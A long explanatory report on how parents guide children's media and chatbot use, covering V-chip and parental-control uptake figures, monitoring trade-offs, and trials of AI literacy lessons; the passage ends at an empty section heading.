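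Rules also have drawbacks, since children who faced more restrictions did less online and had fewer digital skills. The drawbacks may be greatest when parents also lack these skills, because their children learn little about the internet at home and then get less chance to learn by using it. Rules are also easier on a child who has something else to do. Better-off parents in the interviews put more effort into finding offline activities, so their children might spend an hour without a tablet at football practice, while other children might just be bored.

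Enforcing rules also takes effort, and a rule that parents stop enforcing gives the child little protection. Nikken and Opree cite interviews by Evans and colleagues in which some parents avoided limiting television because they could not think of other activities or did not want quarrels.

Restricting a young child's media use is sensible when the parent cannot supervise or explain much, especially if the alternative is no guidance. Permanent restriction is harder to justify for a teenager, who will soon use the same services without anyone's permission.

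### Unequal uptake and unequal benefit

Nearly all this research measures whether parents guide their children's media use, or closely related factors such as parents' attitudes and skills. It does not show whether the same guidance protects children equally well in different families.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of better-off parents and 40% of poorer parents talk regularly with their children about online risks. If these talks cut harm by 30% for the children who have them, they remove 18% of all harm among better-off families and 12% among poorer ones. If they cut harm by 45% in poorer families, perhaps because those children have fewer other people to ask, the larger effect offsets the lower uptake and the talks remove 18% in both groups. But if they cut harm by only 15% in poorer families, because the parents know less about the risks, they remove 6% there.

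Researchers have measured the first kind of inequality much better than the second. Chen and Shi found factors that alter the effects of mediation, such as the child's age, but these do not include the family's income or education. Encouragingly, the online security videos in the American trial helped the least aware parents most, but the trial did not follow their children.

Questionnaires about how often parents talk with their children about media may also miss the quality of those conversations, which may be what helps. *The Impact of Parental Media Attitudes and Mediation Behaviors*, a study of mothers and fathers of young children in China, measured both how often parents talked about media and how well. Children had less problematic media use when either parent communicated better, but not when parents communicated more often. If lack of time or money makes parents less patient, their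 children could benefit less from the same number of conversations, and a survey of frequency would not detect this inequality.

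## How many parents turn on the controls they are offered?

Someone has to switch parental controls on, but they then keep working while the parent is at work, so they ought to suit families with little time to talk about media. The longest record of how many parents switch them on comes from American television.

### The V-chip

From January 2000, US law required every new television with a screen of 13 inches or more to contain a V-chip, which can block programmes based on the ratings broadcast with them. The chip blocks nothing until a parent enters a password and chooses which ratings to allow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011).

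The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Few Parents Use V-Chip to Block TV Sex and Violence* (2001) reports a telephone survey of 800 parents of children aged 2 to 17. Of these parents, 40% owned a television with a V-chip, but only 47% of those owners knew they had one, and 36% of those who knew had programmed it. Overall, 7% of all parents surveyed and 17% of owners were using the chip.

In the same survey, 61% of parents whose older televisions had no V-chip said they would use one if they had it, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Off*. That is more than three times the share of parents with a V-chip who actually used it, so asking parents what they would do is a poor way to predict how many will use a control.

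Use later rose to 15% of all parents, or 42% of those who knew they had the chip. (The Congressional Research Service attributes the 42% to a 2004 survey in one place and a 2007 survey in another, so the year is uncertain.)

These surveys cannot show what would happen if every family had the chip. In 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave new televisions with V-chips to 110 Philadelphia families with children aged 7 to 10, without telling them what the study was about. *Parents’ Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children’s Television Use* (Jordan and Woodard, 2003) reports that 77 families never tried the chip over the following year. Ten families tried but could not get it to work, and 14 got it working and then turned it off. Nine families, or 8%, still had it on at the final visit.

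The researchers had randomly chosen 58 of these families for a personal lesson at home on what the ratings meant and how to program the chip. Of those families, 36% tried the chip, compared with 23% of the 52 families who had no special training. Jordan and Woodard call the difference significant, but in groups this small, a gap at least as large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. After a year, the chip was on in six of the 58 homes that had the lesson, about one in ten, and in three of the 52 others.

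### Phones, apps and chatbots

Recent surveys find much higher use of parental controls. Ofcom (2025), Britain's communications regulator, found in its 2024 survey that 76% of parents of children aged 3 to 17 used at least one of seven technical tools, such as broadband filters and apps that monitor a child's phone. Only 37% used the most popular tool, the controls that manufacturers build into devices. Use falls with the child's age, from 83% among parents of 3- to 12-year-olds to 62% among parents of teenagers.

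FOSI's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025) reports a US survey of 1,000 parents and 1,000 children aged 10 to 17. About half of the parents used controls on tablets, 47% on smartphones and 35% on game consoles. Fortune (2025) gives figures of 43% for laptops and 38% for smart televisions. In a survey of American and Australian families the next spring, FOSI (2026) put the smartphone figure at 49%. Disney and TikTok supported that research, and FOSI did not weight the answers to match the population.

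Company records give far lower figures. Snapchat's Family Center lets parents see whom their teenager is in touch with on the app. In February 2024 Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, told US senators in written answers that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's (Spiegel, 2024, *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel*). Snapchat had about 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17 worldwide in 2023, so roughly 0.7% of them were linked. Even if every linked teenager were American, they would make up at most 2% of the "more than 20 million" American teenagers on Snapchat (Spiegel, 2024, *Testimony of Evan Spiegel*).

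Spiegel also counted only 200,000 parents who used Family Center. Some parents have two teenagers on Snapchat, but others may have linked an account once and stopped checking it.

The best-known figure for Instagram comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, who told the Washington Post that less than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on by the end of 2022, as Social Media Today reports. Meta announced in *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) that the number of American teenagers under supervision had more than doubled in a year, but it did not give the number. A rise from 2% to 5% would fit that claim, as would a rise from 10% to 25%.

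There appears to be no public figure for how many parents use ChatGPT's parental controls. Meta's supervision tools also cover its chatbot, Meta AI, but Meta's *Support your teen with supervision* describes the tools and includes no count of the families who use them. It is unclear whether Character.AI has published a figure, or whether Google has published one for its Gemini chatbot.

### Why surveys and company records disagree

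| Control | Year | Uptake | Out of | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-chip | 2001 | 7% | All parents of children aged 2 to 17, US | Survey |
| V-chip | 2001 | 17% | Parents who owned one, US | Survey |
| V-chip | 2000 | 8% | Families given one, after a year | Home visits |
| Any of seven tools | 2024 | 76% | Parents of children aged 3 to 17, UK | Survey |
| Controls built into devices | 2024 | 37% | Parents of children aged 3 to 17, UK | Survey |
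| Game console controls | 2025 | 35% | Parents of children aged 10 to 17, US | Survey |
| Smartphone controls | 2026 | 49% | Families with smartphone access, US and Australia | Survey |
| Instagram supervision | 2022 | Under 10% | Teenagers on Instagram | Internal figures reported by the press |
| Snapchat Family Center | 2024 | About 0.7% | Daily users aged 13 to 17, worldwide | Company figures |

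Much of the gap exists because the surveys and the companies count different things. A mother who limits her son's phone to two hours a day uses parental controls by FOSI's count, but Snap has no record of it. Her limit may still protect him on Snapchat, so Snap's figure understates how many teenagers have some protection there. Surveys that cover more tools or include younger children will also find more use.

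Parents can also be wrong about what they have switched on. Several of the Philadelphia families programmed the V-chip but missed the last step of locking it with a password, and didn't realise that their settings had no effect. In a telephone survey, they would presumably have said that they used it. Other parents may say they use controls because it seems the responsible answer, or because they set one up years ago on a phone that the child no longer has.

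The accounting rule gives very different results depending on which uptake figure is used. Suppose a chatbot's parental controls cut harm by 30% in the families who use them, the same invented effect as before. If 49% of families used the controls, they would remove about 15% of all harm, but with 2% uptake they would remove 0.6%. The Instagram and Snapchat figures are probably the better guide to chatbots, because chatbot controls also require parents to link their account to the teenager's.

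### Where parents drop out

Parents first have to learn that the controls exist, and telling them once may not be enough. In a Philadelphia study, 35% of families said their new television could not block programmes by rating, although the researchers had told them it could.

Next, the parent has to link accounts. In ChatGPT, the parent sends an invitation and the teenager has to accept it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. Teenagers can also invite a parent. On Instagram, the teenager also has to accept, and only one parent or guardian can supervise each teenager, so separated parents cannot both supervise.

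The girl may refuse supervision. Companies could remove that option, and Meta already enrols 10- to 12-year-olds in supervision automatically on Meta Horizon, its virtual reality service. But being able to refuse may protect a teenager whose father is violent.

After that the parent has to choose settings. V-chip owners had to get through at least five menus, which disappeared if the user was too slow, and only 27% of the mothers felt able to block violent programmes with the adult rating. Chatbot menus may be simpler, but Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* warns that the settings can be tricky to find for someone who doesn't know ChatGPT. FOSI's head, Stephen Balkam, told Fortune that many parents have turned to their children for help. Children who set up their own restrictions will probably also know how to get around them.

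Controls that parents turn on do not always stay on. Of the 23 Philadelphia families who got the V-chip working, 14 had turned it off by the end of the year. With chatbots and social media, teenagers can also end parental supervision themselves. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time. Instagram also lets teenagers stop supervision, though it notifies the parent immediately.

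Supervising one account may not be enough either. Among British 8- to 17-year-olds with a profile on social media, a messaging app or a video service, 56% told Ofcom they had more than one. Of those with several, 23% kept one just for their parents or family to see. A parent who supervises only that profile may see nothing worrying and assume the child is safe.

Parents have to repeat most of these steps for each new service. Since May 2026 they have been able to send one invitation that covers several of Meta's apps, but if the 14-year-old also uses Snapchat and ChatGPT, her parent has to set up two more links.

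### Do parents choose not to use them?

Low uptake is not necessarily a failure. The Parents Television Council, which campaigned for stricter broadcasting rules, found in 2007 that only 11% of adults had used the V-chip or cable controls in the past week. Technology Liberation Front's *Distorting Numbers in the Debate over Parental Controls* (2007) objects that the poll covered all households, although about 68% of American homes had no children. If homes without children never used the controls, 11% of all homes would be about 34% of homes with children (0.11 ÷ 0.32).

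The article concedes that use would be low even with the right denominator, but argues that many parents prefer household rules. It cites a 2006 Kaiser survey in which 85% of parents who let their infants and preschoolers watch television had rules about what they could watch. FOSI's 2026 survey supports the same point for smartphones, as 68% of families had at least one rule and 49% used controls.

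Parents also give sensible reasons for not using controls. Among the Philadelphia families who never tried the V-chip, 32% said they did not need it and 23% said they trusted their children. In Britain, Ofcom found that 43% of parents who knew about broadband filters trusted their child to be sensible (60% among parents of teenagers), and 43% preferred to talk and set rules.

Parents can only decide against a tool they know about, so not all non-use is a choice. In Kaiser's 2001 survey, 53% of V-chip owners didn't know they had one, and 64% of the rest, or 30% of all owners, knew but didn't use it. At most 36% of the non-users could therefore have decided against it. In Ofcom's survey, 93% of parents knew of at least one tool and 76% used one, so about 70% of the non-users knew of at least one. Their non-use is more plausibly a choice, although a parent who has heard of broadband filters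 may not know about the controls in her daughter's chatbot.

Parents may also trust their children without knowing how often the children use AI. In FOSI's 2026 survey, 38% of children said they had used generative AI in the past week, but only 27% of parents said their child had.

A follow-up with 28 families suggests that some parents leave the V-chip off because it is troublesome to set up, and would like it if somebody else did the work. The Philadelphia researchers visited each home, programmed the chip as the parent wished and asked the family to leave it on for a month. The mothers' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10, and 23 of the 25 whose answers Jordan and Woodard report thought they were at least somewhat likely to keep using it. But these families had agreed to the trial, and in the Kaiser survey parents' intentions poorly predicted what they did. Most of the families had also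 blocked only programmes rated for adults or for children over 14, so their children's favourite programmes were generally still available.

Families may also lose little by not using a control. In their studies of home filters, Przybylski and Nash found little or no difference in what teenagers saw, although more than 80% of parents and children in FOSI's 2026 survey said controls worked when families used them.

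### When the protection is already on

Instagram offers a test of turning protections on by default. Since 2024, Meta has automatically put users aged 13 to 17 into Teen Accounts. These accounts are private, block messages from people the teenager is not already connected to, and blur images in private messages that seem to contain nudity. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) explains that the company now also tries to limit what teenagers see to roughly what a film suitable for 13-year-olds might contain.

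Teenagers can change some of these settings more easily than others. Those under 16 need a parent's permission to turn off the blurring. A 16- or 17-year-old can make the account public without permission, unless a parent is supervising it, according to All About Cookies' *How To Set Up Instagram Parental Controls*. According to Meta, nobody under 18 can loosen the content setting without a parent's permission, which a parent can give only with supervision turned on.

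Loosening the content setting takes effort from a parent, so most teenagers, especially the youngest, will probably keep it. Even if most do, that would not show that families like the setting or that it works. The need for permission may also explain some of the growth in supervision, since a 15-year-old who wants looser settings now has a reason to ask a parent to enrol.

A default is weaker if the teenager can undo it alone. Snapchat limits contact to friends and people in the user's phone contacts, and nobody can loosen that limit. But teenagers can change other defaults without a parent's consent, and when senators asked how many had done so in 2023, Spiegel replied that Snap did not have the data. Defaults for teenagers also don't apply to those who pose as adults. A third of British 8- to 17-year-olds who go online told Ofcom that they had given a fake age to get into an app or site.

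Even so, a default needs only a small effect to prevent more harm than a control that few families use. If 2% of families use an opt-in control and it cuts harm by 30% among them, a default that covers 90% of accounts will match it by cutting harm on those accounts by about 0.7% (0.02 × 0.30 ÷ 0.90). If 49% of families used the control, the default would need to cut harm by about 16%.

It is uncertain whether Teen Accounts achieve either figure. Meta reports that teenagers placed in them saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram overnight, but doesn't say how large these effects were. Outside tests have been much less favourable. The research group Cybersecurity for Democracy, the whistleblower Arturo Béjar and organisations founded by bereaved parents tested the safety features by sending messages and comments between test accounts. They concluded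 that most of the features were ineffective, according to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*. Meta called their report "misleading, dangerously speculative", as quoted in Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*, and said that it misstated how the tools work.

In another test, which the Star Tribune published, five young people used Teen Accounts and kept daily logs. Instagram still recommended sensitive content to them, and four of the five reported distressing experiences. The test covered the content controls Meta promised at launch, before it introduced the film-style standard. Five testers are too few to estimate how often this happens, and without a comparison group on ordinary accounts, nobody can tell whether the default reduced the sensitive content they saw.

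## How much can parents see and guide when the medium is a chatbot?

The V-chip could block a violent film because someone had already watched and rated it. Nobody can rate a chatbot conversation in advance, because the chatbot writes each reply for one user when she asks. When the 14-year-old describes her worry about her friend, the chat that follows is new, and no reviewer or other parent will ever come across it.

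An app's age rating cannot cover everything the app might write. Character.AI alone hosts more than 18 million characters, according to Gupta and colleagues. Parents and experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) suggested film-style or game-style ratings for characters, and cards that disclose a character's age, values and likely behaviour. These would help parents rule out some characters, but would be less useful for predicting how a long conversation will develop. In one Reddit post studied by Berkane and colleagues, a parent described finding role-play that began harmlessly and drifted into explicit content.

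Text messages between friends are also private, new and unrated. But unlike a friend, a chatbot is available all night, doesn't get bored and tends to agree. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues add in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* that a chatbot gives a child one tailored answer at once, without the many posts to sort through on a forum, and so could become the first place the child turns for advice.

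Harm can also build up without a single alarming message. Suppose the girl asks the chatbot every night what to say to her friend, and every answer is sensible. After two months she no longer asks anybody else. That may be harmful, but a parent who reads one evening's chat will find nothing wrong.

Parents may miss risks that develop gradually in a child's conversations with a chatbot. Yu and colleagues showed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology excerpts from real Character.AI conversations, donated by users aged 13 to 21. The parents tended to treat a single event, such as a mention of suicide or some flirting, as high risk. The experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm or lasting dependence. The researchers used excerpts because many of the conversations were long. Some took up to 40 minutes to read, which is more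 than most parents could manage every night.

### What parents know and what they discuss

The best figures on parents' awareness come from Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents online in autumn 2025. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of the parents said their teenager used chatbots, 18% said their teenager did not, and about three in ten were unsure. Of the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots.

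Even if every parent who said yes was right, 13 of every 64 teenage users, or about one in five, had a parent who did not know. The real share is higher if some parents said yes about a teenager who does not use chatbots. (Each survey figure has a margin of error of about three points.)

In a Pew Research Center survey, 54% of parents said they have talked with their teenager about using chatbots, 42% said they have not, and 4% had not heard of chatbots. Among parents who had heard of chatbots, 56% said they have talked with their teenager about using them.

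"Ever" is a loose measure, since a single remark about cheating on homework would count. Liu, Wang and Yip (2026) used a stricter one in a preprint, *Parent-Child AI Discussions Are Uncommon*. Berkane and colleagues report that only about a fifth of parents said they had talked with their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months. The two results are compatible, because one covers any conversation at any time and the other covers only conversations about appropriate use in those six months.

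The lower figure probably suits the accounting rule better, because new products and habits soon make an old conversation out of date. If a fifth of parents have such talks, and the talks cut harm by the 30% assumed earlier, they remove 6% of all harm (0.20 × 0.30). The hypothetical education campaign achieved the same reduction, though the 30% is still a guess.

Talking is also less common in poorer families. Among parents with household incomes below $30,000, 43% had talked with their teenager about chatbots, compared with 56% of those with higher incomes. Poorer parents may see less need to, since higher-income parents were more likely to say that their teenager used chatbots, and a parent who thinks their child has never used one has little reason to bring it up. McClain and colleagues do not compare parents by education, and the ethnic differences they describe are in which uses parents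 accept, not in whether they talk with their teenagers.

Parents accept some uses of chatbots far more than others. About eight in ten would be comfortable with their teenager using one to search for information, and about six in ten with help on schoolwork. Only 28% would be comfortable with casual conversation and 18% with emotional support or advice, which 58% oppose. Parents in lower-income households were more accepting of emotional support, at three in ten, and Black parents were more comfortable with it than White or Hispanic parents. Pew Research Center found that 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

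These preferences are hard to turn into a household rule. Parents can allow a nature programme and forbid a crime series, but a child can use the same chatbot to get help with an essay and to talk about loneliness at 2 a.m. Parents may not realise that their children do both. The teenagers in *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (2024) used AI as a friend or confidant, while their parents assumed that they used it for education or to experiment.

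### Why parents may miss emotional support

Berkane and colleagues compared what parents and teenagers wrote about AI companions on Reddit between January 2023 and July 2026. They counted ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT as companions when young people used them for company or comfort. The table shows the share of posts that mention each subject.

| Subject | Teenagers' forums (1,489 posts) | Parents' forums (139 posts) |
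|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Risk: sexual or age-inappropriate content | 6% | 47% |
| Risk: attachment or dependence | 19% | 16% |
| Benefit: emotional support or company | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues argue that parents write about what they can see from outside the conversation. Parents can notice some uses without reading the chat, as when a girl is still typing at 2 a.m. Others, such as sexual messages, stand out when a parent opens the log. A chat about a quarrel with a friend is harder to notice because it leaves no outside sign and looks like any other conversation. This would explain why parents mention dependence almost as often as teenagers do, and sexual content about seven times as often, but rarely mention comfort.

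The names of the apps also fit this explanation. Parents and teenagers mentioned general assistants about equally often, but dedicated companion apps appeared in 24% of parents' posts compared with 49% of teenagers' posts. PolyBuzz was the only companion app that parents named more often than teenagers did, typically after finding inappropriate messages on a child's phone, but only seven parents' posts named it.

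Parents' responses also depended on what they could see. They described restriction in 39% of their posts, supervision in 37% and talking about rules or risks in 32%. Supervision mostly meant reading chat logs, and restriction typically followed a discovery, as when a parent found Character.AI and blocked it. Even the talks about rules or risks were mostly about sexual content. Four posts (3%) described parents using a chatbot together with their children, and those children were young.

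Part of this has a simpler explanation, which is that people tend to post on parenting forums when something has gone wrong. A mother who knows her son feels better after talking to a chatbot has no reason to ask strangers for help, so her knowledge would not appear in these figures. Parents also mentioned emotional support as a use in 19% of their posts, which suggests they overlook it less than the 5% figure implies. Some had noticed this use but did not regard it as a benefit, and others were reacting to news about somebody else's child.

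The sample is also small. The 5% represents seven posts, and restriction leads supervision by only three posts. The percentages describe posts, so they do not mean that 39% of parents restrict AI companions. Teenagers on Reddit are not typical of all teenagers, and the parents' posts are about children of any age. Berkane and colleagues had a language model classify the posts, and it agreed only moderately with human coders on whether a post described emotional support as a benefit.

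The shortage of parents' posts is itself informative. The published counts work out to about 4 posts on young people and AI companions in every 10,000 usable posts on the parenting forums, compared with 13 in 10,000 on the teenagers' forums.

### What parents make of a single exchange

Seeing a conversation is useful only if the parent can judge it. Driscoll and colleagues tested this with 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 and 12 short exchanges, each with a child's question and a chatbot's reply. A language model wrote the exchanges. The researchers kept those that four other parents found realistic but disagreed about, and made them look like ChatGPT conversations.

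The parents often worried more about the child's question than the chatbot's reply. In one exchange, a child asked how to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught, and the chatbot refused to help. A content filter would not flag that reply, but a parent would still want to know why the child had asked. Twenty of the 24 parents said that at least one question might reveal harmful intentions.

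Thirteen parents thought the chatbot had missed what the child really meant. When one child wanted only perfect scores and never to make a mistake, the chatbot offered study strategies and said mistakes were normal. One parent wanted it to first ask what the child was struggling with.

Parents have context that the chatbot lacks. If a son asks how to open a door without a key, his mother probably knows whether he has locked himself out or is trying to get into his sister's room. But she can use that knowledge only if she finds out that he asked. Twenty parents in the study wanted automatic alerts about concerning activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Only one wanted to sit beside the child throughout. These preferences may not predict what parents would actually do, since parents' wishes were a poor guide to their use of the V-chip. Of the 21 parents whose child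 had already used a chatbot, ten had never monitored that use or adjusted any settings.

A single question and reply cannot show dependence growing. Driscoll and colleagues had considered longer conversations, but parents in a pilot took three to five times as long to assess them and raised largely the same concerns. The pilot had only four parents, but its result fits what Yu and colleagues found about parents reacting to single events. Alerts built around parents' wishes might therefore catch the question about the fire but miss two months of nightly chats about a friend.

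The numbers also do not measure how often parents would worry about their own child's conversations, because the researchers deliberately chose exchanges that divided parents and then asked whether each one was concerning.

### Using the chatbot together

Parents can also use the chatbot with their child. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 12 families in their study into six profiles, including "skeptical", "hands-on", "together" and "trusting". The study shows that parents approach the same product very differently, but 12 families are too few to show how common each approach is.

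Co-use lets a parent see how a teenager decides what to do and whether the teenager understands the messages, which a chat log doesn't record. Gupta and colleagues argue that a log is hard to interpret without the tone and history of the conversation, and that insults or threats may be part of a game. In their study, when a character asked one girl for her Instagram name, she immediately made one up, and her mother was surprised by how confident she was. Another mother saw that her son took longer than she had expected to notice the sexual undertones in a chat. Another girl thought a character was joking when it encouraged heavy drinking, until her mother pointed out what it had said.

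However, teenagers behave differently when a parent is watching. One boy said he felt freer to insult the characters when his mother wasn't there. One girl ignored the rules she had agreed on with her mother because rude characters were fun to play with. Berkane and colleagues add that a teenager is unlikely to confide in an AI companion while a parent looks on. A mother who tries Character.AI with her daughter may learn how the girl handles a rude pirate character, but not whether she tells the chatbot that she is lonely.

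The families in this study were also unusually well placed to make co-use work. Ten of the 11 had household incomes of at least $100,000, ten of the mothers had a degree, and most families described trusting relationships. One mother said that exploring the app together could be risky for a parent and child who did not already talk openly. Only one of the teenagers had used an AI companion before, so the study provides little evidence about co-use with a teenager who already depends on one.

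The teenagers enjoyed co-use. Several found the characters less fun to use alone, and some said they would rather use them with friends or family. Gupta and colleagues suggest that companies could offer shared sessions, which might make co-use easier to start. But those sessions would offer something different from the comfort a girl might want from a chatbot at night.

### Does monitoring make teenagers less willing to ask for help?

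Most of these difficulties would disappear if parents could read everything. Some parents interviewed by Driscoll and colleagues said safety should come before privacy, and only a few raised privacy as a separate concern. Parents of older children asked for full transcripts less often, and some thought an older child should be able to seek help with a sensitive subject without fearing that a parent would read it. The researchers did not interview any children.

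Children seem to like monitoring much less. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave one star, and the children said the apps had damaged their relationship with their parents. Angry children are more likely to write reviews, so the average child is probably less hostile. But a teenager who resents monitoring can often avoid it. One parent on Reddit knew their daughter was deleting her chats.

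The more serious risk is that a teenager who expects a parent to read her messages will stop writing about what troubles her. The chatbot then cannot direct her to a crisis line, and the parent does not find out what is wrong. In the 2015 European survey, children under stricter rules went to their parents for help less often, but the survey could not show that the rules were the cause.

Whether monitoring helps overall depends on how many troubled teenagers it reveals to parents and how many it discourages from speaking openly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 teenagers are in serious trouble and 30 of them would tell a parent if nobody monitored their chats. Under monitoring, perhaps only 20 would. If half of the other 80 still chat where their parents can see, and the parents recognise the problem in half of those cases, they discover another 20 and know about 40 in all. But if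 only ten tell a parent under monitoring, a quarter of the other 90 still chat openly, and parents again recognise the problem in half of those cases, they discover about 11 more and know about 21 in all, fewer than the 30 they would have known about without monitoring. None of these studies measured the quantities that determine which outcome occurs.

The balance between privacy and parental oversight probably shifts with age. Reading the whole log is easier to justify for a 9-year-old, who has fewer secrets to protect and fewer ways to avoid a parent's monitoring. For teenagers, the experts interviewed by Yu and colleagues preferred to involve parents only in a crisis and otherwise protect the teenager within the chat. Parents in the study also wanted to hear about sex, drugs and bullying.

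Driscoll and colleagues propose a compromise in which the child's chats are private by default. Parent and child would agree on who may see what, why and for how long, and the chats would become private again once the concern had passed. This would at least spare a teenager the shock of discovering that her mother has been reading her messages for months. But it would not protect a girl whose father is a danger to her, because she is in no position to negotiate with him.

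### Which lessons carry over from older media?

Parents restrict and supervise their children's chatbot use and talk with them about it, much as they did with the internet. As before, better-off parents talk more, and parents and children give different accounts of what happens at home.

Reverse causation is likely to be at least as big a problem as it was in research on television and social media. If parents block a companion app after finding something alarming, the teenagers with the most troubling use will often have the strictest rules.

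Time limits should carry over to chatbots reasonably well as a way to reduce use. A rule that keeps phones out of bedrooms applies to every chatbot, including those a parent has never heard of. But time is a crude measure of harm, since ten minutes of bad advice to a suicidal teenager could do more harm than three hours of role-play with a fictional character. Rules about content carry over badly, because a parent can forbid an app but cannot know which subjects will come up in one that is allowed.

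In some ways, the case for talking to teenagers is stronger for chatbots than it was for television. A parent could see a violent programme without asking, but may learn that a teenager gets emotional support from a chatbot only if the teenager mentions it. Berkane and colleagues therefore recommend conversation over monitoring. They also think parents need to know what a teenager gets from the chatbot to judge whether taking it away would do more harm than good.

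No one has tested whether such conversations reduce harm. In the television experiments, adults' comments changed children's views more readily than their behaviour. Similarly, a parent might convince the 14-year-old that the chatbot makes mistakes and agrees too easily, but she might keep confiding in it because it is comforting. Reviewers also found no consistent link between parents' conversations and problematic social media use, which is more like dependence on a chatbot than watching violent cartoons is.

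The way a parent talks may matter too. The older children in Nathanson and Yang's experiment responded better to questions than to statements, so a parent could ask what the chatbot is good for, or what it said about a quarrel with a friend. But those children were 12 at most, so this is weak evidence about a teenager who talks to a chatbot every night.

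## Does knowing more about AI protect the people who use it?

Nobody checks adults' chatbot conversations or takes their phones away at night, so what they know about AI is their main protection apart from the safeguards the maker builds in. Schools, charities and researchers therefore teach AI literacy to users, both children and adults.

A user who knows more about AI might get better work out of it, spot more of its errors, or be less easily persuaded by it or attached to it. Doing one of these well does not guarantee doing the others well. The 14-year-old could write excellent prompts for a history essay and catch the chatbot giving a wrong date, yet still confide in it at 2 a.m. because it is kind to her.

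Literacy programmes often measure only whether people feel they have learned something. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI* reports that 89% of students say they better understand what AI and machine learning are. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) compares surveys of 205 pupils before a workshop and 163 after it, with no control group. Researchers also know little about what teachers do with AI after their training, as *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) points out.

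### Four lessons put to the test

Four recent studies compared people who had a lesson with people who did not, and looked beyond how much they felt they had learned:

- Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, ran a workshop for French pupils on how chatbots work and fail, with practice in judging answers.
- Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave Estonian pupils in their last school year a text about ChatGPT's workings, limits and sensible use.
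- Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, showed Australian adults without degrees an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions.
- Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had American adults play a language model in training, for example by predicting the next word. The comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

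| Study | People | Test came | Taught | Not taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerc and colleagues | 116, aged 13 to 15 | Two days later | Asked a follow-up question 59% of the time after accepting a vague prompt | 28% |
| Puppart and Aru | 36, aged 18 to 19 | At once | Accepted 49% of wrong answers | 56% (difference not significant) |
| Ayre and colleagues | 592 adults | At once | Intention to ask risky questions: 2.42 out of 5 after the animation, 2.69 after the images | 3.12 |
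| Fan and colleagues | 274 adults | At once | Odds of giving in to persuasion 42% lower | |

Three of the studies assigned people at random. The French school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the taught classes may have been better at science to begin with.

The French workshop is the best evidence that a lesson can help pupils use AI well. Two days after it, pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils who had taken the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who had not taken it. Their final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. The workshop lasted two hours and did not cover how to notice flattery or when to avoid AI.

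### Learning to doubt the right answers

Spotting errors is harder to teach, because a lesson can also make people doubt correct answers. The Estonian pupils solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them. With only 36 pupils, the result for wrong answers is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of 13. The result for correct answers was clearer, as pupils who had read the text rejected 37% of them, compared with 19% in the other group. Those who had read the text also felt better informed about using ChatGPT wisely.

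Across all eight puzzles, the taught pupils misjudged about 43% of the advice and the others 37.5%. The gap would be wider with a more reliable chatbot. If only 5% of its answers were wrong and the pupils behaved the same way, the taught group would misjudge 37% of the advice (0.05 × 49% + 0.95 × 37%) and the others 21%. People who reject a correct answer may lose only the time it takes to work it out again, but those who keep finding the chatbot was right will probably stop checking.

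In two experiments by Peters and Scharlau, people classified images with help from an AI whose advice gradually got worse. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*.

More specific advice worked better. The Australian materials explained which health questions are risky, such as asking what a blood test result means for you. People who saw them were less inclined to ask those questions, but just as willing to ask safer ones, such as what a blood test measures. The Estonian text failed to teach this distinction. However, Ayre and colleagues measured intentions straight after a compulsory lesson, and they note that people often don't act on their intentions.

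Knowing the subject may protect people more than knowing about AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Wrong suggestions often misled even the most experienced radiologists, whose accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, but they hurt the least experienced much more, lowering their accuracy from 80% to 20%.

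AI errors can mislead even doctors who have been trained in AI. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, describes a trial in which 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI literacy training diagnosed six cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and these doctors tended to anchor on the flawed suggestions. Every doctor in the trial had the training, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

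### Persuasion, labels and reminders

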